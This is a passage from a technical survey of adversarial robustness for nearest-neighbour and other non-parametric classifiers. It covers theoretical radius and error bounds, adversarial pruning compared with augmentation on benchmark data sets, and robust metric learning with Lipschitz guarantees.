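The r-optimal regions help to explain why. The stored points that lie in those regions and have the matching label are r-separated, so pruning could have kept that set. Pruning keeps the largest r-separated set, so it keeps at least as many points. The share of points it keeps is therefore at least the best possible robust accuracy, up to sampling error. A classifier trained on the remaining points is robust at nearly all of them. The last step is to show that new inputs behave like the stored ones.

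With pruning, 1-NN reached a robust accuracy of about 80% on a noisy version of the half-moons, and the histogram classifier about 70%. So pruning doesn't fix a classifier that handles the empty space between classes badly.

### A radius that varies from place to place

A single r can be too large for some parts of a data set and too small for others. Suppose class A occupies the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11 on a line, and class B occupies the interval from 2 to 3. No classifier can be robust beyond a radius of 0.5 at both 1 and 2. But at 10, a radius of 3.5 is possible without making the classifier worse anywhere else.

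*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) replaces the fixed radius with a region that adapts to the data. Its target classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier at every point where data can occur, and gives any other input the label of the nearest such point. The protected region around x contains every point closer to x than to any place where the other label is at least as likely. In the example, this region extends 0.5 to the right of 1 and 3.5 to the left of 10.

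With these regions, robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. No equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger protected regions everywhere. However, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy disappears partly by definition, because the protected regions shrink towards nothing where the classes meet.

As long as k/n shrinks to zero, k-NN converges to this target if and only if k grows faster than log n. When k grows no faster than log n, k-NN fails for much the same reason as it does when k is fixed. The chance that a particular group of c log n neighbours is misleading falls only as a power of 1/n, while the number of separate groups grows almost as fast as n. Some group near the boundary will therefore almost certainly be misleading.

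For a million stored points, log n is about 14, compared with 5,300 under the 2018 condition in two dimensions. The two results cover different regions, though. If the nearest place where the other label is more likely is at distance D from x, the 2021 region extends only D/2 in that direction, while the 2018 result covers almost the full distance if the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust that far. The 2021 condition leaves out the dimension m because m stays fixed while n grows. But the number of groups of points that balls can pick out grows roughly as n to the power m + 1, which suggests a practical k of around m log n. For MNIST, that is about 8,600, which is more than the number of images of any one digit.

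### How much smoothing does an attack call for?

None of these results gives the size of the remaining error for a given n and budget. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, calculated it for random noise. They also objected that the 2018 analysis ignores the area near the decision boundary, where mistakes are most likely. In their setting, η is smooth and crosses 1/2 with a non-zero slope, and noise moves each test input a distance ω in a random direction. With the best choice of k, the excess error of k-NN over the Bayes-optimal classifier is of the order of

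ω² or n^(−4/(m+4)), whichever is larger

For a million stored points in two dimensions, noise begins to matter when ω reaches about 0.01, ignoring constants. Below that level, the error from limited data outweighs the effect of the noise. Adding the same noise to the stored data makes no difference to k-NN's performance in the large-sample limit until ω reaches about 0.05 in this example.

An attacker who knows the classifier can do far more damage than random noise. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, split that damage into two parts. Let E_r be the classifier's error rate under an attack with L2 budget r, minus the clean error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Let E₀ be the same quantity without an attack, and B_r the probability that an input has both of the classifier's labels within distance r. For every classifier and every distribution,

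½ (E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r

The proof compares excess errors at a single input. Suppose η = 0.6, so that the Bayes-optimal classifier is wrong 40% of the time. If the attacker can't change the classifier's output, the excess error is 0 when that output is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0. If the attacker can make the classifier output either label, the classifier is wrong whatever the true label is, and the excess error is 0.6. In general, the excess error at a vulnerable input is between 1/2 and 1, so counting each such input as a full error overstates the excess error by at most a factor of two.

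This also explains the difference from random noise. When noise carries an input across the boundary, η is usually close to 1/2 there, so the changed prediction adds almost nothing to the average error. A deliberate attack there adds at least 1/2. Under the conditions that Xing and colleagues assumed, the unavoidable increase in error is of order r for an attack and of order ω² for noise. At a distance of 0.01, that is 0.01 compared with 0.0001.

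A classifier can reduce B_r by having a shorter, simpler boundary, which means smoothing over larger areas. Zhang and colleagues analysed a local polynomial classifier, which divides the space into boxes of width h, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box, and outputs 1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. Let β measure the smoothness of η. For β up to 1, this means that η changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power β. The best width is then of the order of

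n^(−1/(2β+m)) or r^(1/(β+1)), whichever is larger

The first expression is the usual compromise between averaging out label noise and blurring real detail. The second comes from the same choice as in the island example. Suppose η crosses 1/2 to form a feature of width h. It can differ from 1/2 by about h^β there, so erasing the feature adds about h^β × h = h^(β+1) to the error. Keeping it exposes the inputs near its edges to attack, which adds about r. The two amounts are equal when h = r^(1/(β+1)), so smoothing away anything narrower reduces the error.

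With 10,000 stored points in two dimensions and β = 1, the best box width without an attack is about 0.1. It stays the same until r reaches 0.01, then doubles to 0.2 by r = 0.04. If the points are spread evenly, each box then contains about 400 of them instead of 100. The corresponding change for k-NN would be to multiply k by four, although Zhang and colleagues didn't analyse k-NN.

For the hardest distributions in the class studied, part of the excess error under attack depends only on r. More data can't remove this part, because even a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution would have it. If η is rougher in some directions than others, the roughest direction determines how fast this part grows with r.

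### The price in clean accuracy

Heavier smoothing erases some real features and so causes mistakes on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for β up to 1 and with enough inputs near η = 1/2, no method can achieve the best rate on both clean and attacked inputs once r is well above n^(−(β+1)/(2β+m)). This is the value of r at which the attack begins to determine the best width.

The conflict may be mild. In their example, with one coordinate, β = 1 and r = 1/√n, keeping the best clean rate raises the excess error under attack by a factor of n^(1/24). For a million stored points, that factor is 1.8, again ignoring constants. In a simulation with 3,000 points, they gradually allowed more excess error on clean inputs. The excess error under attack stayed nearly constant, then fell, then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

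The best width depends on β, which nobody knows in practice. Zhang and colleagues showed that choosing the width by measuring error under attack on held-out data usually still achieves the best rate. Choosing it by clean accuracy, as is common for k in k-NN, tends to give too little smoothing when an attack is possible.

### From the limit to real data

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude from their 2020 results that adversarial examples for non-parametric classifiers are mostly caused by the training methods. This is convincing for the half-moons dataset, where a few thousand points fill the space, but much less so for images, because their theorems don't establish how large the training set must be or how much it helps that real images occupy only a small part of pixel space.

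The theory also covers only distances fixed in advance. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorems allow any metric, but if k-NN ran on an encoder's features, the guaranteed radius would apply to changes in the features, not the input. Their proofs also require that the weight of each stored point in the vote doesn't depend on the labels. An encoder trained on the labels of the same stored examples breaks that condition, because the labels help determine which points count as neighbours.

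## Is it better to add adversarial examples to the stored data or to remove conflicting points?

A defender who keeps 1-NN and a fixed distance measure can change only the stored data, either by adding attacked copies (augmentation) or by deleting conflicting points (pruning). Augmentation usually does more harm than good for 1-NN, although it may look safer because it discards no data and resembles the standard defence for neural networks.

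### How a correctly labelled copy can do harm

Suppose the stored data are two points on a line, one of class A at 0 and one of class B at 0.4. 1-NN puts the boundary at 0.2, so each point has a robustness radius of 0.2. The smallest successful attacks move A to just above 0.2 and B to just below it. Augmentation stores these perturbed copies with their original labels, so the stored points from left to right are now A at 0, B just below 0.2, A just above 0.2 and B at 0.4. 1-NN puts a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbouring points, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An attacker now has to move either original point by only 0.1, half as far as before.

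Either copy alone would increase its original's radius. With only A's copy in the data, the boundary moves to 0.3, so A's radius rises to 0.3 and B's falls to 0.1. But the radii of two correctly labelled points from different classes can't add up to more than the distance between them, here 0.4, because the label has to change somewhere between the two points. Without any copies, 1-NN already splits that total evenly, so no set of copies can raise both radii.

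The harm depends on how far the copies move. If each moves 0.1, the boundary stays at 0.2. If each moves 0.3, the copies pass each other and both radii fall to 0.05.

Repeating the process restores some of the lost robustness. If the defender attacks the two original points again and stores the new copies as well, the radii rise to 0.15. A third round raises them to 0.175, and further rounds bring them closer to their original value of 0.2. A neural network may benefit more from attacked copies because it has to fit them all with one set of parameters and may shift its whole boundary to do so, whereas 1-NN gives each copy its own cell.

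### Deleting as few points as possible

Yang and colleagues proposed adversarial pruning as a defence for any non-parametric classifier. The defender chooses r, links every pair of stored points that have different labels and lie less than 2r apart, then deletes the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every link (a minimum vertex cover). The classifier uses only the remaining points, which are r-separated.

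For example, suppose class A has stored points at 0 and 0.1, class B has stored points at 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, and 2r is 0.4. The B point at 0.3 is less than 2r from both A points. Deleting it removes every conflict and moves the boundary from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Point | Class | Radius before pruning | Radius after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | A | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | B | 0.1 | mislabelled |
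| 0.9 | B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | B | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The radius at 0.1 rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but new inputs near 0.3 now get the wrong label. If these five points are also the test set and the attacker's budget is 0.15, pruning raises robust accuracy from 60% to 80% and lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 80%. Pruning also reduces the radius at 0.9 and 1.0, because the deleted point kept the boundary farther from them.

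With two classes, the smallest set of points to delete can be found efficiently because every link joins an A to a B, which makes the graph bipartite. A matching is a set of links that share no endpoints. Any vertex cover must include at least one end of each matched link, so it can't be smaller than the largest matching. In a bipartite graph, the smallest vertex cover is always the same size as the largest matching. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a largest matching in time proportional to e√n, where e is the number of links and n the number of stored points, and a smallest vertex cover is easy to derive from that matching.

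With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard. A simple approximation is to pick any conflicting pair, delete both points, and repeat until no conflicts remain. The remaining points are still r-separated, and the method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. In the example, it would delete the B at 0.3 and one of the A points.

Vos and Verwer (2021) point out in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that the matching also limits what any defence can achieve. No classifier can label both points of a conflicting pair correctly when each can be perturbed by up to r, so every classifier fails on at least one point in each matched pair. With two classes, the number of points that pruning deletes equals the smallest number of stored points that any classifier can fail on at radius r.

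Pruning also takes less work because it runs once, before anyone has chosen a classifier, and needs no attack, whereas augmentation has to attack every stored point.

### Protecting points with reliable labels

The largest r-separated subset can change abruptly when the data change slightly. If the example had two more B points, at 0.31 and 0.32, the smallest deletion would remove both A points, leaving no class A in the data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri objected to this instability in 2018, before Yang and colleagues' paper, and designed a "robust 1-NN" that protects some points from deletion.

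For each stored point, their algorithm averages the labels, 0 or 1, of the k nearest stored points, where

k = 3 log(2n/δ) / Δ²

If the average is more than Δ away from 1/2, the point gets a confident label, which is the majority label among those k points. The algorithm protects a stored point if its own label matches its confident label and every stored point within distance r has that same confident label, so two protected points never conflict. It then deletes as few unprotected points as possible to separate the classes by a gap of r (rather than 2r), and runs ordinary 1-NN on the remaining points.

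With enough data, the method has a robustness radius close to r at inputs in dense regions where one label is clearly more likely everywhere within slightly more than r of them. Plain 1-NN loses its robustness in such regions unless the label is certain.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri compared robust 1-NN with plain 1-NN and two augmented versions. One augmented version added a copy of each stored point made with the attack under test, and the other added copies made with every attack in the experiment. They used three two-class data sets:

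- half-moons, with 2,000 stored points in two dimensions
- MNIST ones and sevens, with 2,000 stored images of 784 pixels each
- Abalone, with 500 stored shellfish described by seven physical measurements, where the task is to tell whether an animal is older than 10.5 years

They set Δ to 0.45 and δ to 0.1. With 2,000 stored points, this makes k about 157, and a label counts as confident only if at least 95% of those k neighbours agree. They tuned the perturbation size for each augmented version, and r for robust 1-NN, on separate validation data, so neither method had a tuning advantage.

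On the half-moons and Abalone, robust 1-NN had higher accuracy under attack than all three alternatives at every attack size, for both white-box attacks. On MNIST, it did slightly worse than the others against small changes and better against large ones. Attacks that used a substitute model, without access to the real classifier, reduced accuracy less but produced a similar pattern. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri attribute the weaker MNIST result to sparse data, since 2,000 images cover little of a 784-dimensional space.

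These experiments counted mislabelled inputs as failures, so any errors caused by deleting useful points counted against the result. The attacks were weak, however. Both white-box attacks were of an older kind that follows a straight line or a smoothed copy of the classifier, and they moved each input by a fixed amount. A fixed step can jump over the thin regions that augmentation creates. In the two-point example, a step of 0.25 from A lands between 0.2 and 0.3, where the label is A again, although a step of 0.15 would have worked. Augmented 1-NN may therefore have been even less accurate than the experiments suggest.

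### Nine data sets and an exact attack

Yang and colleagues removed that problem for 1-NN by measuring the defences with their exact region-based attack. They used the same nine data sets and L-infinity measure as in their comparison of attacks. They reduced the images to 25 features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They did this partly because pruning needs distances that vary. If every feature is 0 or 1, any two different points are exactly 1 apart in L-infinity, so distance cannot be used to tell which points conflict.

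For each defence, they averaged the radius over 100 test points that the defended classifier had labelled correctly, then divided that average by the corresponding average for the undefended classifier. A score above 1 means the defence increased the average radius. For augmentation, they attacked each training point once, added the adversarial copies that had moved by at most 0.3, and retrained. For pruning, they set r to 0.3. The 1-NN results follow, with clean accuracy measured on 200 test points.

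| Data set | Augmentation score | Robust 1-NN score | Pruning score | Points kept by pruning | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| austr. | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 93% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| cancer | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 98% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| covtype | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 71% | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 67% | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST 0 v 6 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 | 61% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
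| Fashion-MNIST 3 v 5 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 87% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 68% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| halfmoon | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 57% | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 86% | 97.5% | 96.5% |

Augmentation made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine data sets, as the two-point example would suggest, while pruning made it more robust on all nine. Robust 1-NN had the same score as pruning on four data sets, as would happen if no stored points had passed its confidence test. Where the scores differed, pruning did better. Yang and colleagues think this is because pruning approximates the r-optimal classifier, while robust 1-NN approaches the Bayes-optimal one.

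The 3-NN results were similar. Augmentation scored above 1 only on the cancer data, at 1.06, while pruning scored between 1.13 and 3.31. Augmentation did much better with trees, scoring above 1 on six of nine data sets for both single decision trees, with a high of 2.36, and random forests, with a high of 1.19. In these experiments, only the nearest-neighbour results support Yang and colleagues' statement that augmentation "usually" leaves a classifier worse than undefended.

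Their trees were at most five levels deep, so each had at most 32 leaves. That is too few to give each of thousands of attacked copies its own region, which may be why the copies did less harm. Pruning still scored higher than augmentation in 35 of the 36 comparisons across the four classifiers. The exception was the random forest on austr., where pruning scored 1.04 and augmentation 1.07. The scores for 3-NN and random forests are less certain because Yang and colleagues could use only their approximate attack there, so each score is a ratio of two numbers that may both be overestimates.

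### Was augmentation given a fair chance?

Stopping after one round probably lowered augmentation's scores. In the two-point example, the radius is smallest after the first round and then recovers. More rounds might have brought the low scores back towards 1, but nothing in the example suggests they would have risen much above it.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) reports more success with attacked examples in a different kind of classifier. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained neural networks that label a new row of a table by reading a set of stored, labelled rows. Djilani gradually replaced the stored rows with attacked versions, without changing the network's weights, and robustness improved on several benchmarks. In the two-point example, the same replacement would make 1-NN mislabel both original points, because A's copy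 would be just above 0.2, B's copy just below it, and the originals gone. Whether attacked examples in the stored data help or harm therefore depends on how the classifier uses them.

Yang and colleagues chose r = 0.3 because it balanced robustness and accuracy for pruning, and used the same value as the limit for augmentation. This probably made little difference to augmented 1-NN, because the undefended classifier's average radius was between 0.029 and 0.151, so most copies would have been well within the limit. The copies' main weakness is that the exact attack puts them just across the boundary. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's tuned copies are a better test of augmentation, and they still did worse than robust 1-NN on two of three data sets.

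The choice of r matters much more for pruning. At r = 0.1, pruning's scores for 1-NN fall to between 1.00 and 1.19 on eight of the nine data sets. It deleted no points from the cancer data, one from Fashion-MNIST 3 versus 5, and three of the 13,007 from MNIST 1 versus 7. At r = 0.5, it left three data sets so unbalanced that Yang and colleagues reported no score for them. The choice of r does not change which defence comes out ahead, though. Even at r = 0.1, pruning never reduced the average radius of 1-NN, whereas augmentation nearly always did.

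The half-moons are the exception at r = 0.1, where pruning scored 2.60 and lowered clean accuracy only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Raising r to 0.3 increased the score slightly, to 2.78, but cut accuracy to 84.0%. A defender would do better to choose r separately for each data set.

### What the score leaves out

Yang and colleagues averaged the radius only over correctly labelled points, so a defence's score can rise when it mislabels difficult points. In the five-point example, the average radius is 0.38 before pruning. After pruning, the four correctly labelled points average 0.45, which gives a score of 1.18, an improvement. If the mislabelled point counts as having a radius of zero, the average is 0.36 and the score is 0.95, a loss.

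With the same correction, the 1-NN score falls from 3.09 to 2.32 on fourclass and from 4.69 to 4.45 on diabetes, but all nine scores stay above 1. Most of the changes in clean accuracy are also too small to mean much with only 200 test points, though the drop from 100% to 75% on fourclass is real.

Averages can also mislead because very large radii at some points raise them. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label, as pruned 3-NN did on the diabetes data at r = 0.5, with 66.0% accuracy. Pruned 1-NN at r = 0.3, which had the highest score in the table, had the same accuracy. Its boundary may be far from most inputs mainly because it hardly ever outputs the rarer label. At r = 0.5, pruned 1-NN scored 10.71 on the same data, again with 66.0% accuracy.

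The matching bound suggests that the setting explains this result. Pruning kept 67% of the diabetes training points at r = 0.3, so no classifier could be robustly correct on more than 67% of them at that budget. A classifier that gives every input the same label comes close to that limit. For the half-moons, the limit was 57%. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri measured a robust accuracy of about 80% for pruned 1-NN on noisy half-moons, but they pruned at r = 0.1 and used an attack budget of 0.09.

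Pruning worked more convincingly on the cancer data. It deleted ten of 483 points, and the average radius rose by 41% with no change in clean accuracy. Some of its deletions from the MNIST images also look reasonable, since the ones and sevens it removed resemble each other.

Yang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the size of the allowed change. Such curves can avoid the problems of an average because they show accuracy at each size. But these curves use 100 test points that the classifier labels correctly, so every curve begins at 100% even if the defence lowered clean accuracy. To get robust accuracy, a reader has to multiply each curve by the classifier's clean accuracy. The area under each full curve is the average radius. For 1-NN, pruning raises that area from 0.029 to 0.075 on Fashion-MNIST 0 versus 6, and from 0.070 to 0.097 on MNIST 1 versus 7.

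In these experiments, pruning guarantees a radius smaller than r, even at stored points. Yang and colleagues measured conflicts in L-infinity distance, but their 1-NN uses Euclidean distance. With 25 features, converting between the two norms reduces the guaranteed L-infinity radius to 0.3/√25, or 0.06.

### Smaller budgets

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, independently tested pruning with much smaller budgets, between 0.005 and 0.1 in L-infinity distance. They tested trees rather than nearest neighbours, using ten two-class data sets and optimal attacks. They measured robust accuracy, which counts misclassified inputs as failures.

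For single decision trees, pruning left the average robust accuracy unchanged on six of the ten data sets, lowered it on three and raised it on one. On the diabetes data, which both studies used, Yang and colleagues' pruned tree scored 2.22 with r = 0.3. Vos and Verwer's pruned and unpruned trees both had a robust accuracy of 70.8% with a budget of 0.01. At such a small budget, few stored points conflict, so pruning deletes little.

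Another reason for the poor results, according to Vos and Verwer, is that an ordinary tree-learning algorithm may still put its boundaries too close to the remaining points. This applies less to 1-NN, which always puts the boundary halfway between neighbouring stored points of different classes. But the lack of conflicts at small budgets affects 1-NN just as much, as the cancer data at r = 0.1 show.

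How often pruning helps therefore depends on the kind of data. According to UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, a post from the research group behind the method, many image and audio data sets are already r-separated, while data sets of extracted features often aren't. Hagai and Weiss argue that separation is normal in image benchmarks because testers choose perturbation budgets too small to change an image's true label. If the classes are already far enough apart, pruning deletes nothing, and the defender needs more data or a better distance measure.

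## Does a learned distance that separates the classes make nearest neighbours robust?

A defender can also keep every stored point and change how the classifier measures distance. Metric learning fits a distance to labelled data, usually so that examples of the same class are close and examples of different classes are far apart. But the attacker changes the original features, and the learned distance may magnify that change more than it widens the gap between the classes.

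The simplest learned distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which multiplies each input by a matrix G and then measures Euclidean distance. G can stretch, shrink or combine features. With M = GᵀG, the squared distance between x and z is

D(x, z) = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)

If G stretches a feature tenfold, a difference in that feature counts a hundred times as much in D.

### The exact radius

Suppose 1-NN stores a point a with the right label and a point b with the wrong one, and labels x correctly. The attacker needs a change v that satisfies

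D(x + v, b) ≤ D(x + v, a)

The term vᵀMv appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

2v · M(b − a) ≥ D(x, b) − D(x, a)

The decision boundary is therefore still flat in the original input space, but it is now perpendicular to M(b − a). The shortest successful change points along M(b − a), so the L2 robustness radius is

ρ = [D(x, b) − D(x, a)] / (2‖M(b − a)‖)

*Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) both derive this formula. With many stored points, each pair still contributes one flat boundary, so the exact 1-NN search and the lower bounds for larger k work as they do for Euclidean distance.

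Take a = (−1, −0.05), b = (1, 0.05) and x = a. Under Euclidean distance, the two stored points are about 2.0 apart, D(x, b) is 4.01, and the radius is about 1.0. Now stretch the second feature a hundredfold. The learned distance between the classes rises to √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2. But M(b − a) is now (2, 1000), so the radius is

104 / (2 × 1000) ≈ 0.05

The learned distance puts the classes five times as far apart, but the attacker needs a change only about a twentieth as large. The label now depends almost entirely on the second feature, in which the classes differ by only 0.1 in the original units. Raising that feature from −0.05 to just above 0.002 is enough to change the label.

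A learning algorithm could reasonably choose this distance. Suppose members of the same class typically differ by 0.5 in the first feature and by 0.001 in the second. The gap between the classes is then four times the spread within a class in the first feature and a hundred times the spread in the second. On clean data the second feature is much more reliable, so an algorithm that favours compact, well-separated classes will stretch it. But the attacker can change a feature by more than its natural spread within a class.

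Rescaling can also increase robustness. Suppose the second feature is pure noise, with x at (−1, 0), a at (−1, 1.5) and b at (1, 0). The Euclidean radius is 0.35. If the learned distance ignores the second feature, x and a coincide and the radius rises to 1.0.

### Standard metric learning against Euclidean distance

Wang and colleagues tested which of these effects is more common. They learned distances on six data sets and computed exact 1-NN radii for 1,000 test examples from each. They compared four standard methods, NCA, LMNN, ITML and LFDA, with their own, adversarially robust metric learning (ARML). Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) maximises a smoothed version of leave-one-out accuracy, in which each training point gets its label from the others. Large margin nearest neighbor (LMNN) keeps each point's nearest same-class neighbours close and pushes other classes beyond a margin.

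Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at the stated L2 budget, in per cent.

| Data set | Budget | Euclidean | NCA | LMNN | ARML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 96.7 / 72.6 | 97.5 / 54.8 | 96.8 / 0.1 | 97.6 / 77.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 85.5 / 39.4 | 88.4 / 16.6 | 85.8 / 0.9 | 87.3 / 43.2 |
| Splice | 0.2 | 68.0 / 32.3 | 87.0 / 59.6 | 81.0 / 46.7 | 87.0 / 63.0 |
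| Pendigits | 0.2 | 96.8 / 65.3 | 96.6 / 41.4 | 97.1 / 43.0 | 97.2 / 65.6 |
| Satimage | 0.15 | 89.2 / 35.8 | 89.7 / 29.0 | 90.8 / 33.5 | 90.5 / 39.5 |
| USPS | 1.0 | 95.5 / 41.5 | 94.4 / 11.2 | 95.4 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 43.5 |

On five of the six data sets, all four standard methods were less robust than Euclidean distance at every budget tested. On MNIST, LMNN had almost the same clean accuracy as Euclidean distance, but its robust accuracy was 0.1%, compared with 72.6% for Euclidean distance. The radii are exact, so a weak attack can't explain the difference.

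Splice, a dataset of DNA sequences, is the exception. Euclidean 1-NN classifies it poorly even without an attack, and NCA and LMNN improved both clean and robust accuracy. Many of the 60 features are probably irrelevant to the label, as in the example where ignoring a noisy feature increased the radius.

### Training on the radius instead of the gap

ARML uses the radius formula as its training objective. It starts from Euclidean distance and repeats the following steps:

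1. Take a training point x and leave it out of the stored data. Otherwise its nearest neighbour would be itself, and every distance would seem to work perfectly.
2. Choose at random one of its ten nearest same-class points and one of its ten nearest other-class points, using the current distance.
3. Put the three points into the radius formula, and adjust G by gradient ascent to increase the average result over the training set.

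Multiplying M by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the formula equally, so ARML can't improve its score by making all distances larger. The hundredfold stretch in the two-point example wouldn't improve the score either, because it would reduce the radius. Choosing neighbours at random makes training faster, but the objective then only approximates the true radius, so Wang and colleagues used the exact search for the final test.

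ARML had the highest robust accuracy on all six data sets at the budgets in the table, and its clean accuracy was at least as high as that of Euclidean distance. But on every data set except Splice, its robust accuracy was at most 5.2 percentage points above that of Euclidean distance. On Pendigits, the difference was 0.3 points, or three test examples. ARML's advantage over NCA and LMNN is large mostly because those two methods were less robust than Euclidean distance.

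For larger k, Wang and colleagues could only give a range for robust accuracy, with a lower bound from a certificate and an upper bound from an attack that uses only the classifier's output labels. With k = 11 on MNIST and perturbations of up to 1.0, the range was 72.4% to 92.3% for ARML, 64.0% to 89.6% for Euclidean distance and 0% to 66.4% for LMNN. ARML was more robust than LMNN on these test images, since their ranges don't overlap, but the ranges for ARML and Euclidean distance do overlap, so they don't show which of those two was more robust.

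The conference's reviewers, in NeurIPS's *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020), objected that there was no comparison with earlier methods for robust metric learning. Most of those methods aim to withstand noisy data, not a deliberate attack. Yang, Guo and colleagues did compare some of them, together with a robustness term of their own that they added to LMNN. For each training point with a same-class neighbour and an other-class neighbour, the term is

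max(τ² − ρ², 0)

where τ is a target radius. If the other-class neighbour is at least as close, the penalty is τ². Points that already have a radius above τ add nothing, so training concentrates on the vulnerable ones. In ARML, by contrast, raising a radius from 2.0 to 2.1 counts as much as raising one from 0.1 to 0.2.

On a small version of MNIST, with 2,000 training images, the robustness term raised LMNN's average radius from 0.153 to 0.223 and its clean accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%. However, an existing method that encourages M to use fewer directions reached an average radius of 0.222 without the robustness term and 0.226 with it. Almost any sensible form of regularisation may therefore provide much of the gain.

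Yang, Guo and colleagues measured accuracy under random noise but not under attack. Noise with an average length of 0.294, well above the average radius, lowered the accuracy of their improved LMNN by only 0.4 points. But random noise is a much easier test than an attack of the same size.

### A distance that varies from place to place

A single matrix M stretches the space the same way everywhere. In Touza's evolutionary method, each feature's weight depends on where the input lies, so a feature can matter a lot in one region and little in another. A genetic algorithm chooses the weights by repeatedly combining and mutating the best candidates.

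An attacker who moves the input now also changes the rule for measuring distance. Touza's guarantee allows for this. The guaranteed 1-NN radius is the margin in the learned distance divided by 2κ, where

κ = √Λ + Kϱ/√μ

Here Λ and μ are the largest and smallest squared stretches that the method allows in any direction, K limits how fast the matrix M can change from place to place, and ϱ is the largest possible length of an input. The first term, √Λ, is the stretch that a fixed distance would have, and the second accounts for the change in M.

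This guarantee is extremely weak. With the settings in Touza's experiments, the formula makes κ larger than 2,400 on any standardised data set, so even a margin of 10 guarantees safety only up to a radius of about 0.002. That κ allows for the most extreme distance the search could have chosen, so the true radii may be much larger. Touza didn't measure them or run any attacks.

Touza did test random noise, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to standardised test inputs from 13 data sets. Mean accuracy fell by 3.8 points with Euclidean distance, 4.1 with LMNN, 5.8 with the evolved local distance and 6.5 with NCA. The largest drop, 14.3 points, was with a distance based on the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. This distance gives every direction equal variance, so it applies the most stretch to the directions in which the data vary least, much like the hundredfold stretch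 in the two-point example.

Touza's training objective includes a term that rewards a wide relative gap between the distances to the nearest same-class and other-class points. In a smaller comparison on 11 data sets, this term raised mean accuracy from 81.2% to 81.7% under noise and from 87.3% to 88.0% on clean data, so it did not reduce the damage from noise. Touza attributes the poor results under noise mainly to sharp distances, which let one very close neighbour dominate. The method usually selected k = 1, which is more sensitive to noise than a vote among several neighbours.

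### The general bound

The margin bound for latent representations still holds for a nonlinear encoder, but the exact formula does not. If the latent margin is δ and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, the robustness radius in the input space is at least δ/(2L).

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) proves this for 1-NN with any encoder. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves more generally that any classifier robust to feature changes of size s is robust to input changes of size s/L.

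For a Mahalanobis distance, L is the largest singular value of G, the greatest factor by which G stretches any vector. In the hundredfold example, the latent margin grew from 2.0 to 10.2 while L grew from 1 to 100, so the guaranteed radius fell from 1.0 to 0.051, almost exactly the true radius. In the noisy-feature example, the margin grew from 0.5 to 2.0 while L stayed at 1, so the guaranteed radius quadrupled. Separating the classes improves the guarantee only when the margin grows by a larger factor than L.

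The guarantee can shrink even when the true radius doesn't, because L measures the largest stretch in any direction, including directions that don't affect the label. If we add a third feature to the two-point example, with the same value at both stored points, and stretch only that feature a hundredfold, the guarantee falls to 0.01. But changing the third feature adds the same amount to both squared distances, so the true radius stays at 1.0.

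For neural networks, L is also usually unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this bound is typically far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so L is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs of layers, the product is about a million.

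Wu and colleagues get a usable L by averaging the encoder's features over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ and no feature vector is longer than F, the averaged encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most

(F/σ) × √(2/π)

The margin can't exceed 2F, so the guaranteed radius is at most about 1.35σ, even with Wu and colleagues' tighter version of the bound. More noise raises that limit, but it also blurs the features and may reduce the margin. The average has to be estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

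Khan and colleagues instead penalise the encoder during training whenever it stretches the distance between an image and a noisy copy by more than a target factor. They point out that a lower target also draws the classes closer together, so lowering it doesn't necessarily increase the guaranteed radius. Training doesn't enforce the target exactly, either. With a target of 0.032 on CIFAR-10, the average factor was 0.081, and 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded the target. The guarantee depends on the largest factor, which is at least 0.081 and could be much larger.

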